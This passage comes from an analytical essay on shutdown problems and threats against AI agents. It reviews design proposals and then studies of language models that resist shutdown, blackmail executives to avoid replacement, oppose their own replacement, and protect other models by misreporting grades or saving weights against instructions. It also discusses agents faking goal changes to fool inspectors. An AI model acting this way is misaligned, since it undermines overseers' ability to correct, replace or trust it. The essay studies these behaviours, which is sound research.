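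Carey's main objection is that a programming error can remove the agent's reason to listen to the human. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which, but there is a 10% chance that the agent has a sign error in its code and reads the −50 as 54. Both possible results of the risky action then look better than 1, so nothing the human says can change the agent's choice, including an order to shut down. The disaster happens in 5% of cases, which is an expected loss of 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, she would do better not to use the agent.

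Programming the agent to obey every shutdown order, whatever it believes, makes it worth using again. The human tells it to take the safe action and shuts it down if it disobeys, a policy worth 0.9 on average. However, a faulty agent will bypass the point where the order would reach it if it can find a way to. Carey concludes that uncertainty about values can't replace a working shutdown button, because people need the button most when something else in the system has gone wrong.

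### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley proved that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to control their shutdown buttons. Results of this kind assume, among other things, that the agent can rank all its options. If such an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, it will prefer the long one as soon as that life gets slightly better. Thornley therefore proposes training agents that don't rank lives of different lengths against each other.

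Thornley calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and measures its length by when the agent shuts down. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it prefers 20 accurate records in 20 periods to 19 in 20 periods, but has no preference between either of these and 10 accurate records in 10 periods. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so the agent always chooses 20 records over 19 and chooses at random when the lengths differ.

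Real choices usually affect the chances of many lifespans. Thornley compares this to a prize wheel in an ice cream shop. If you have no preference among the flavours on the wheel, you won't pay the seller to make one of them more likely. Similarly, the agent won't give anything up to make one lifespan more likely. It compares two options separately for each lifespan, supposing each time that it will live that long. If one option is better for some lifespans and worse for none, the agent chooses it, however likely each lifespan is.

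Suppose the records agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the man will erase it at once if it refuses, and a 1% chance that he will do so even if it yields.

| | Yield | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of immediate erasure | 1% | 90% |
| Utility if erased at once | −5 | 0 |
| Utility if it survives | 95 | 100 |
| Expected lifetime utility | 94 | 10 |

A maximiser of lifetime utility yields, because yielding is worth 94 to it and refusing is worth 10. Thornley's agent does better by 5 if it refuses than if it yields, whether it is erased or survives. It therefore refuses, and would still refuse if the demand were only 0.01.

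The example would be different if yielding made the agent completely safe and refusing made erasure certain, as in the simplest version of the threat game. Yielding would then guarantee the long life and refusing the short one, so the options would have no possible lifespan in common. The agent would therefore have no preference between them and would choose at random, so it would sometimes yield. The same would happen if only one of the options made erasure impossible.

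Thornley replies that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly 0. If it did, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept a bet that lost everything if that length occurred and gained nothing otherwise. This is a good reply, although it means that a one-in-a-million chance of erasure after yielding makes the difference between refusing every time and choosing at random. The problem would return for an agent that rounded very small probabilities down to 0, as some philosophers have suggested for other reasons.

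The rule so far doesn't cover choices in which one option is better at some lengths and worse at others, such as whether to check the backup system. Checking loses 3 if the agent shuts down within ten periods and gains about 15 if it lives longer. Thornley extends the rule by putting the utilities at different lengths on a common scale and adding them up, still ignoring how each option affects the probabilities of the lengths. The designers can choose the scale so that the agent behaves as though an early shutdown is unlikely and nothing it does could change that. This agent then checks the backup system, which the agent with the short horizon wouldn't do.

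This makes the agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running afterwards, it will make another $100. The chance of shutdown before then is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so the user can expect about $100 from work and $3 from theft. The agent steals, because theft earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley answers that people can switch the agent off without resistance and retrain it to dislike stealing. That works for mistakes that people notice and can repair.

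Ignoring the probabilities also doesn't guarantee that the agent will never resist. If surviving an attempt to resist would be good evidence that the agent is powerful, it may expect a long life after resisting to be better than a long life after submitting. Thornley expects this will seldom matter, because surviving without resisting is also evidence of something good, that people are willing to let the agent carry on. He and others have had good results training simple simulated agents by lowering their reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life. Nobody has yet shown that this method would work on a system capable of fighting its operators.

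### What indifference does to coercion

A threat of shutdown can't coerce an agent that would give up nothing to avoid being shut down. This indifference is a more reliable defence than a policy of refusal, because the agent has no reason to yield even after someone has threatened it. Anyone who knows this also has no reason to make the threat, unless they would enjoy carrying it out.

The agent's overseers also can't use the threat of shutdown to make it work harder or tell the truth about its plans. Guive's proposed test, in which experimenters threaten to delete a model to find out whether it is scheming, would be of little use, since an indifferent schemer could accept deletion as calmly as an honest model. This seems a small loss if the overseers can still switch the agent off, because they wanted the threat mainly as a substitute for control.

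A more serious limitation is that indifference covers only what the designers count as shutdown. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as a particular signal that tells the agent to shut itself down, so that the agent will still look after itself. A robot collecting litter should wait for a gap in the traffic even if it doesn't mind its operator switching it off. But a car that crushes the robot doesn't send the signal, and neither does a man who wipes a server. If the records agent thinks the man will destroy it without sending the signal, its life counts as the same length either way, and he is threatening to make that life worthless. It then compares 95 with 0 and gives in.

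A broader definition that included any destruction of the program would make this threat ineffective, but he could still threaten to cut the agent off from the records and leave it running with nothing to do. The agent would lose 100 this way too, even though it survived. It would be safe only if it didn't mind being useless, and then it would have little reason to work. Utility indifference has the same gap, because it compensates the agent only for events the designers listed.

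### Agents that want to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) goes further and proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Negative rewards like those Martin and colleagues considered are one possible way to do this. To make such a system useful, its developers would put obstacles between it and its off switch, and remove them once it had done some work. For example, they could lock the switch in a safe with a code that only a skilled hacker could break.

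Goldstein and Robinson see three advantages in giving an AI system the goal of shutting itself down. Shutdown is easier to define and to reward in training than human flourishing. The system can also complete this goal, whereas a machine told to make a thousand paperclips might go on counting them forever in case it had made a mistake. Finally, the goal works as a tripwire. If the system learns to hack, it will use that skill to shut itself down and will have no reason to use it on anything else.

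If the records agent were built like this, the man's threat to erase it would become an offer. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 to the agent at the time it happens, and nothing else is worth anything. The agent would refuse to falsify the records because he has promised to erase it for refusing. But he could instead offer to erase it tonight in return for one set of false records. If the hospital will let it shut down after 100 periods of work, that is worth about 37 to it today, while erasure tonight is worth nearly 100. The design therefore makes the threat of erasure useless to criminals but lets them offer erasure as a bribe, which they can do very easily.

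Critics have also worried that such a system would extort people itself, because the quickest way to get someone to switch it off may be to do something terrible, or threaten to. Most AI systems would have a reason not to try this, since people would respond by shutting them down, but this system would want that response.

One suggested reply is that people should give in at once and shut the system down. This ends the danger, and nobody has to trust the system to keep its word, because it can't carry out a threat after it has stopped running. The reply works for a system that only makes threats, but not for one that thinks it has to hurt someone first to be believed. Giving in at once also means that a system which has discovered that threats get it shut down will never do the work it was built for.

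Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem for whoever designs the obstacles. They suggest that developers shut down a misbehaving system slowly, reducing its computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone. If that delayed the end by 200 periods, misbehaving would be worth about 13 to the agent in our example, compared with 37 for doing its work. They also point out that after a failure the developers have learned something and the system is switched off, so they can try again.

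That is reassuring if the system produces disturbing pictures to annoy its users, but much less so if it can kill people on its first attempt. A slow shutdown also requires the developers to resist the threat while it is still dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson themselves mention that a system that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none of them was left running.

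### Rewriting the utility function

A sufficiently capable agent could also make itself harder to threaten. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI system might rewrite its utility function so that giving in to blackmail is extremely unpleasant for it. (The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues think it fails in some environments, because a clever agent would choose some of its goals for their effect on others.)

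Suppose the records agent gives itself a penalty for yielding. If the penalty is 96, yielding to a demand of 5 is worth −1, so the agent prefers certain erasure. For a threat with an execution probability of 50%, a penalty of 46 is enough. After this change, the agent no longer has to force itself to stick to a policy, because it now wants to refuse.

According to Miller and colleagues, it usually makes sense for an agent to change its utility function in this way if it expects the change to be an improvement by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of the new function. An agent so powerful that nobody could threaten it would have no reason to make the change. With the numbers used earlier for policies of refusal, the change raises the agent's utility, measured by its old function, from 97.5 to 99.

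The last condition is hard to meet, because the agent would do even better by pretending. If everyone believed it had changed when it hadn't, it could still yield to the unconditional threatener and would expect 99.95. Threateners know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. The agent could show them its code, or let a program that everyone trusts inspect it. Miller and colleagues point out that even then, the agent might have hidden something like a computer virus that will later restore its old goals.

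The agent must also decide what counts as blackmail. Miller and colleagues ask how it would distinguish someone who insists on $80 out of $100 from someone who insists on $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. If the records agent defines blackmail too broadly, it might refuse a reasonable instruction because the operator has mentioned that she replaces systems that don't work, but if the definition is too narrow, the man can rephrase his demand to fall outside it.

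Changing its goals can also expose an agent to new threats. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system that wants paperclips and forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. So that each can trust the other, both change their goals to care equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. A third system then threatens them with war unless they change again, to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. The extra thumbtacks make this worth accepting under their mixed goals, so the original paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips after two changes that each looked sensible. It could have prevented this by making itself refuse any later change that was bad by its original goal. Its allies would also trust it less if a later change could easily erase its new liking for thumbtacks.

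In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it changes itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which serves the maximiser's original goal of having more paperclips.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal uses the same trick to benefit the agent's owner. The owner makes the agent mind some harmless event exactly as much as a real loss, so that threateners can threaten the harmless event instead. The hospital could put a worthless file on the server and make the agent regard the file's deletion as just as bad as its own erasure. The man can then threaten to delete the file. He is as likely to get his false records as before, but if the agent refuses and he carries out his threat, the hospital loses only the file.

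Suppose the agent yields half the time and the man punishes every refusal. Under the original threat, the hospital loses either 5 or 100, an average of 52.5. Under the new threat, it loses either 5 or nothing, an average of 2.5. The agent gains as much as the hospital by its old utility function, but it gains nothing by its new one, because it minds losing the file as much as it would have minded erasure.

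*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains why a threatener might go along with this. The new threat should be no harder for him to carry out and just as likely to succeed, whereas a commitment never to yield leaves him worse off. The owner also doesn't need to estimate how many threats to expect. But the threatener has to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate, and if he is indifferent between the two threats, he may still choose the original. The owner could fix this by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to the original, at the risk of a disaster if a threatener hasn't heard about the surrogate.

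Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the second threat exactly as often as an ordinary model gives in to the first. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas, and the model should not give in to that.

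The researchers compared four ways of producing this behaviour:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, so that the model answers surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and answers the translation in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals;
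- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

The researchers normally took 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. At first, some models never gave in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Before testing, the researchers therefore had to write instructions that made the models' ordinary behaviour more varied and more sensible.

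Fine-tuning matched the ordinary answers most closely, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The fine-tuning experiments trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on 32. Training the model on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4. With the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced answers.

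They also checked for side effects, since a model that had learned to avoid burning money in general might waste effort on preventing it. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models could reason before answering, and by more than 10 when they couldn't. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 did as well as before.

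These results show that a model can treat one kind of threat like another without much damage to its other abilities. The models were old when the paper appeared, and newer ones may follow the simple prompt better. More importantly, the experiment had no real threatener, so it couldn't show whether anyone would choose to threaten the surrogate. The threats were also aimed at people and businesses, and the model could only give in or not. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the right response is harder to define when the target can fight back. If the restaurant owner could answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, it is unclear what he should do when money is burned instead. A threat to erase an agent that can resist raises the same difficulty.

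### The loss of performance

Thorstad objects that designing AI systems to accept shutdown reduces their performance. He also doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect these systems to resist shutdown, so he thinks developers might give up performance to solve a problem they don't have.

The objection is clearly right about some of these designs. The short-horizon agent neglects the backups, Thornley's agent steals $2 and loses the chance of another $100, and a shutdown-seeking system stops work as soon as it finds a way past its obstacles. Goldstein and Robinson call such a loss a "safety tax". They think it should worry even people who take the risk of resistance seriously, because some companies will avoid the tax by building a more dangerous system. They suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only during development and giving the finished product a different goal. This would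 avoid most of the tax, but the finished product would lack the tripwire.

The loss of performance seems to depend on how much of the agent's ordinary decision-making the design affects. The three-step procedure for surrogate goals intervenes only when it detects a surrogate threat, which is probably why Oesterheld and colleagues found so little damage. A change to how an agent values its whole future affects nearly everything it does. If Thorstad is right that resistance is unlikely, even a moderate loss would be hard to justify. But an agent that did maximise lifetime utility would hand over as much as 5% of its future's value to anyone with a 5% chance of destroying it, and its owner should count that as a loss of performance too.

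## How language models respond to threats of shutdown

An agent that maximises lifetime utility and has good periods ahead of it should avoid destruction whatever it is doing. It should prefer a pause to deletion, give up nothing to save anyone else, and give in to a threat that is likely enough to be carried out. Researchers have put language models in situations relevant to these predictions, though usually to study other questions.

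Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. It is unclear what would count as its lifetime. It could be the current conversation, which is usually short, or every conversation ever run on the same weights, with thousands going on at once.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In *Shutdown resistance in large language models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 models maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would switch it off. They counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

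When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if shutdown interrupted its task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

The high rates don't show how much the models had to lose, because an agent will resist whenever resisting has no downside and is likely to work, whether its future is worth 100 or 0.1. The effect of the wording is more informative. Shutdown would have ended Grok 4's run at the same point under every instruction, so an agent that cared only about its own future would have resisted equally often under all of them. Grok 4 must therefore have given some weight to the instructions, and in the end enough to outweigh whatever it stood to lose.

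In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which is a stricter measure than Palisade's. In many of the runs they counted as failures, the model was trying to submit its answers early or save them.

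| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the maths, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown until it has handed in its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also eliminated the behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs of that version of the test, so we can be about 95% confident that its true rate of non-compliance there is below 0.3%.

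Warning Gemini that it would be wiped made no difference to its behaviour. The warning should have mattered a great deal to an agent that counts every future run of its weights, because it raises the loss from one interrupted conversation to everything the model would ever do. When the shutdown came after the maths, Gemini complied every time. It had nothing left to finish by then, so an agent that valued survival only as a means to its task would also have complied, while one that valued survival for its own sake would still have resisted.

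But Gemini may not have believed the warning. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite advance notice, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. If it also doubted that anyone would wipe it, we can learn little from its compliance about what it would do if it were sure. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that there could be a mild preference for survival, but they think the test is too sensitive to wording to measure one. In their own version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own.

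### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and others working with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether a model would threaten someone to prevent its shutdown. The model could infer from a fictional company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

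According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers tested 16 models. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes their finding that models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

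An agent that maximises lifetime utility would attempt blackmail even with a 1% chance of success, because if it does nothing, the company shuts it down and it gets 0. The rates of blackmail are roughly what we would expect from such an agent, but an agent that only wanted to finish a job would behave in the same way. The models had instructions to pursue a particular goal, and they often referred to it in their reasoning. One model reasoned that its goal was to serve American interests, and that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve them afterwards.

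Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. A score of zero means less if the developers trained the model on similar tests, as they did with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). After this training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which had no such training.

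Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would carry over better. They began with an older model, Sonnet 4, and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the system's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked just as well, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

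After this training, a model facing replacement still listed blackmail among its options, but rejected it because the company's leaders had made a legitimate decision that the model had no right to resist by unethical means. The model could have reasoned this way even if it stood to lose something by being replaced. In terms of lifetime utility, the training may have left V unchanged but made blackmail so bad for the model that V could no longer outweigh it.

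Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in more recent models from six developers. Some models secretly altered an experiment they objected to, helped a user hide a fraud, mislabelled data or coached people to disclose confidential information. The models mostly weren't trying to save themselves, though Lynch and colleagues also mention sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro in a scenario where an agent faced shutdown. Because the researchers deliberately searched for situations that would produce failures, their results don't show how common these are in ordinary use.

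### Judging one's own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) compared a model's decisions in two roles. Asking it directly whether it wants to survive is a poor test, because its developers may have trained it to say no. The researchers first told the model that it was the system a company was using, gave it test results for itself and a slightly better system, and asked whether the company should switch. They then gave it the same choice and the same figures, but told it that it was the proposed replacement. If it opposed the switch in the first role and supported it in the second, they counted this as self-preservation bias.

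The study used 1,000 scenarios and 23 models. The bias appeared in more than 40% of scenarios for 13 of the models, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Share of scenarios with the bias |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

A maximiser of lifetime utility that believed what it was told about its role would score 100%, because it would oppose its own replacement and support its own installation regardless of how the two systems compared. The models instead showed the bias mostly when the new system was less than 2 percentage points better, and less often as the gap grew. They behaved as though they valued staying in place enough to accept a small loss of performance, but the evidence for the new system could outweigh that preference.

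Some reluctance to switch is reasonable, since switching has drawbacks, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge the two systems as outsiders. In that role, the models often chose to keep the old system when the gap between the two was small. Models cast as the proposed replacement tended to make the same decisions as they did as outsiders, but the most biased models often decided differently when cast as the system in use. The bias seems to come mainly from models resisting their own replacement, not from overselling themselves as candidates.

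The researchers then changed the instructions for two versions of a model called Qwen3-30B, one of which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Added to the instructions | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A mention of a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's utility before your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
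| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

An agent that regarded a fine-tuned version as itself would lose nothing by the change, so the effect in the third row is in the direction that lifetime utility predicts. However, it is small in the version without reasoning. The last row is harder to explain as confusion about instructions, because the bias remained in almost a third of scenarios after the model was told to accept replacement.

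Reasoning reduced the bias in other models too. Turning it off in the smaller Qwen3-8B raised the rate from 41.6% to 85.6%. If the models had a stable goal of survival, more reasoning should have helped them pursue it. But a model that reasons may also notice that it is being tested. When the instructions mentioned an evaluation, the bias fell from 33.2% to 19.7% in the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B but did not fall in the non-reasoning version.

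In another variant, the system in use had a known tendency to produce malicious or insecure code. A model that weighed the danger to the company sensibly would have shown less bias than before. Three of the six models tested did, but the other three showed slightly or considerably more.

None of these models was really facing replacement. They were playing a role set by their instructions, so their answers may not show how they would respond to their own replacement. The researchers came closer to a real case by telling each model its own name and giving it published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement in at least 51% of trials against every challenger, including those with lower scores.

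Sonnet 4.5's low rate may therefore come from deferring to any challenger rather than weighing the evidence. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are also the two models that Anthropic trained on situations like its blackmail test, some of which gave the model a chance to save itself from shutdown. Their scores may be a poor guide to how models without that training behave.

### Protecting other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether models would protect another AI system. In some tests, the model graded the other system's work, and a low grade would lead to that system's shutdown. In others, the model managed the server that held the other system's weights. They measured how often the model misreported the results, interfered with the shutdown, saved the weights against instructions, or behaved differently when it thought nobody was watching.

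All of this happened in some runs. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that nothing in the instructions mentioned protecting the other system (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). A model protected the other system more often when company records showed that the two had worked well together. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the eight models, found the same pattern, though its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points.

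World-directed utility, or a general dislike of seeing others harmed, fits these results better than lifetime utility does. A maximiser of lifetime utility could have a selfish reason to save a useful colleague, just as the records agent has a reason to look after the backup system. This would fit the stronger effect for systems with a good record. But the models also favoured systems that had cooperated badly with them, from which they could expect little help.

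The replication also replaced the other AI system with a human employee whose company would fire him for a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI system, so loyalty among machines can't fully explain their behaviour.

*I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026), an article on a Duke University site, suggests two other explanations. Models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from their training text, or their training against causing harm may have generalised to deleting a working AI system. The second would explain why some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, openly refused the task and called the shutdown unethical.

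More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect other systems more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models protected other systems more often than larger ones, though the rate did not fall steadily with size. A single shared motive would not easily explain these differences.

### Audits and threats

The experiments so far are about resisting, but *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* is closer to the question of when an agent gives in. It repeated the blackmail test with three models and told them the probability of an audit was 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, and the models mentioned the probability more often in their reasoning.

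A maximiser of lifetime utility would attempt blackmail at all five audit probabilities, because a model in this test faces deactivation anyway and an audit can't take away anything more. Suppose that blackmail has an 80% chance of working without an audit, that an audit always defeats it, and that the model's future is worth 100. With a 95% chance of an audit, blackmail is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4, while doing nothing is worth 0. The critical risk therefore doesn't explain why a model would hold back when it is likely to be caught, although the pattern looks similar.

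The answer changes if the model thinks the company might relent. With a 20% chance of this, doing nothing is worth 20 and blackmail is worth 80(1 − p), where p is the probability of an audit. Blackmail is then the better choice only if p is below 75%, so the model should blackmail as often at 50% as at 0, and stop before 95%. If the model's estimates varied between runs, the overall rate of blackmail could decline gradually as p rises, so the results don't rule out a calculation of this kind, but they don't require one.

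The stated probability of an audit may also work as a hint that someone is testing the model. In a separate condition, the instructions included an explicit statement that the scenario was an evaluation. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour about as much as a high audit probability did. It had a partial effect on DeepSeek-R1 and hardly any on Claude Opus 4. Deterrence therefore seems to explain the response to audit probability better for Opus 4 than for Sonnet 4.

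*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* also tested warnings that, if the model misbehaved, the company would lay off its engineering team or deactivate other copies of the agent. Neither warning had a consistent effect, although the models generally acknowledged the harm to others. An agent that maximises lifetime utility, and counts only utility from its own run, would ignore these warnings too. The result is puzzling because models in the experiments on protecting others took risks for systems they had merely worked with. Perhaps a model gives less weight to harm to others when it faces deactivation itself.

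*From 8B to Frontier* describes a related experiment in which some models were told that a compliance team would review their actions and others that no human would see them. The models fell into five groups with different response patterns, so it is risky to predict one model's reaction to a threat from another's.

Auditing a model during training differs from telling it about an audit in its instructions. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) studied training in which a model can earn reward by exploiting flaws in an automatic scorer. Occasional audits used a more reliable score and imposed a penalty. Three versions of the audit had the same expected penalty of 1: a 2% chance of losing 50, a 5% chance of losing 20, and a 20% chance of losing 5.

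All three audit schemes would equally deter an agent that compared expected utilities, but frequent audits worked better. A judge preferred the model's answers in 67.2% of comparisons after training with rare, severe audits, hardly more than the 66.6% after training with no audits. This share rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, probably because a model in training learns from penalties it has received, and it seldom receives a rare one. If so, training would be a poor way to teach a model to fear unlikely but terrible punishments like those threatened against the records agent.

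Some users threaten models to get better answers, and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2025 that this tends to work. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you, but will you care?* by adding threats or offers of tips to difficult exam questions. Neither generally had a significant effect on a model's overall score. They could improve or worsen performance on individual questions, but nobody could predict which. This is only weak evidence that models don't care about threats, because a model that is already doing its best can't give better answers, however much it wants to, and it has little reason to believe that a user can destroy it.

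### Four explanations

The simplest explanation of the maths experiments is that the models were following their instructions to finish the problems. Until those instructions ranked shutdown above the maths, it was unclear what the models should do. This accounts for nearly everything Rajamanoharan and Nanda found. It doesn't explain why models inflated another system's grade when they had to grade it honestly, or why Qwen3-30B often kept opposing its replacement after being told to accept it.

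A second explanation is that the models treated survival as a means to completing their task. A commenter on the Google DeepMind investigation argued that the models reasoned this way in the maths test, as people had long expected capable AI systems to do. On this view, clearer instructions worked only because current models give even higher priority to following instructions. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful but useful action, and longer and more demanding training may strengthen this reasoning.

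In reply, one of the investigators distinguished the reasoning "shutdown would stop me finishing this task" from a general tendency to preserve oneself. That reasoning is enough to explain the results, so he no longer regarded them as evidence of the general tendency. The commenter saw no real difference, since a model would only need to notice that staying on is useful for many other tasks too.

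If a model values survival only for its current task, V is the value of the work it has left, which falls to 0 when the model finishes. A threat of shutdown would then have some force at the start of a long project and none at the end. Gemini's behaviour after it had handed in its answers fits this pattern. The model's reasoning in the blackmail test also fits, because it referred to its goal and treated decommissioning as an obstacle.

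The third explanation is imitation. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and left it unprepared for situations where it could act on its own. It therefore treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, an expectation it had probably learned from science fiction.

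Some good evidence supports this. In a related test about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario called the AI system something other than Claude, though a maximiser of lifetime utility would lose just as much under any name. Researchers also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

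Imitation could also explain why models protect colleagues, since loyalty is common in human stories. But human text contains an example of almost every behaviour, so the explanation is hard to refute. The stories about good AI systems may also have changed the model's values as well as its expectations about how such a system behaves. Blackmail harms its victim just as much when the model is imitating a character who fears death.

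The last possibility is that some models have a lasting preference for survival. In 2023, Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires and found that models with more training on human feedback more often expressed a wish to avoid shutdown, according to Davaripour's *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). In his own experiments, Davaripour had a small model choose between stopping and continuing to run. He points out that choosing to continue doesn't show that the model has a motive to survive.

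Some bias remained after the models were instructed to accept replacement, and Migliarini and colleagues conclude from this that self-preservation is a robust objective that competes with safety instructions. This conclusion seems too strong. A model with a lasting preference for its own survival would presumably care about its actual weights, but the models in their main experiment supported whichever system they had been told they were. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own case under its own name, it usually agreed to be replaced by its successor.

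de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, show what a lasting preference might look like by creating one. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. The training consisted of single questions and answers. Asked whether it was alive, for example, the model learned to say that it wasn't alive biologically, but that shutting it down would lose its unfinished work and what it had learned about its users.

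The researchers then tested the trained model in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another model talked to it for up to eight turns, and a third rated the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The self-preserving behaviour carried over to the new scenarios, most strongly when the training examples had explained at length why the model's survival mattered to it. In one scenario, the model was a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts. A user asked several times for only a short note about an incident, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it running.

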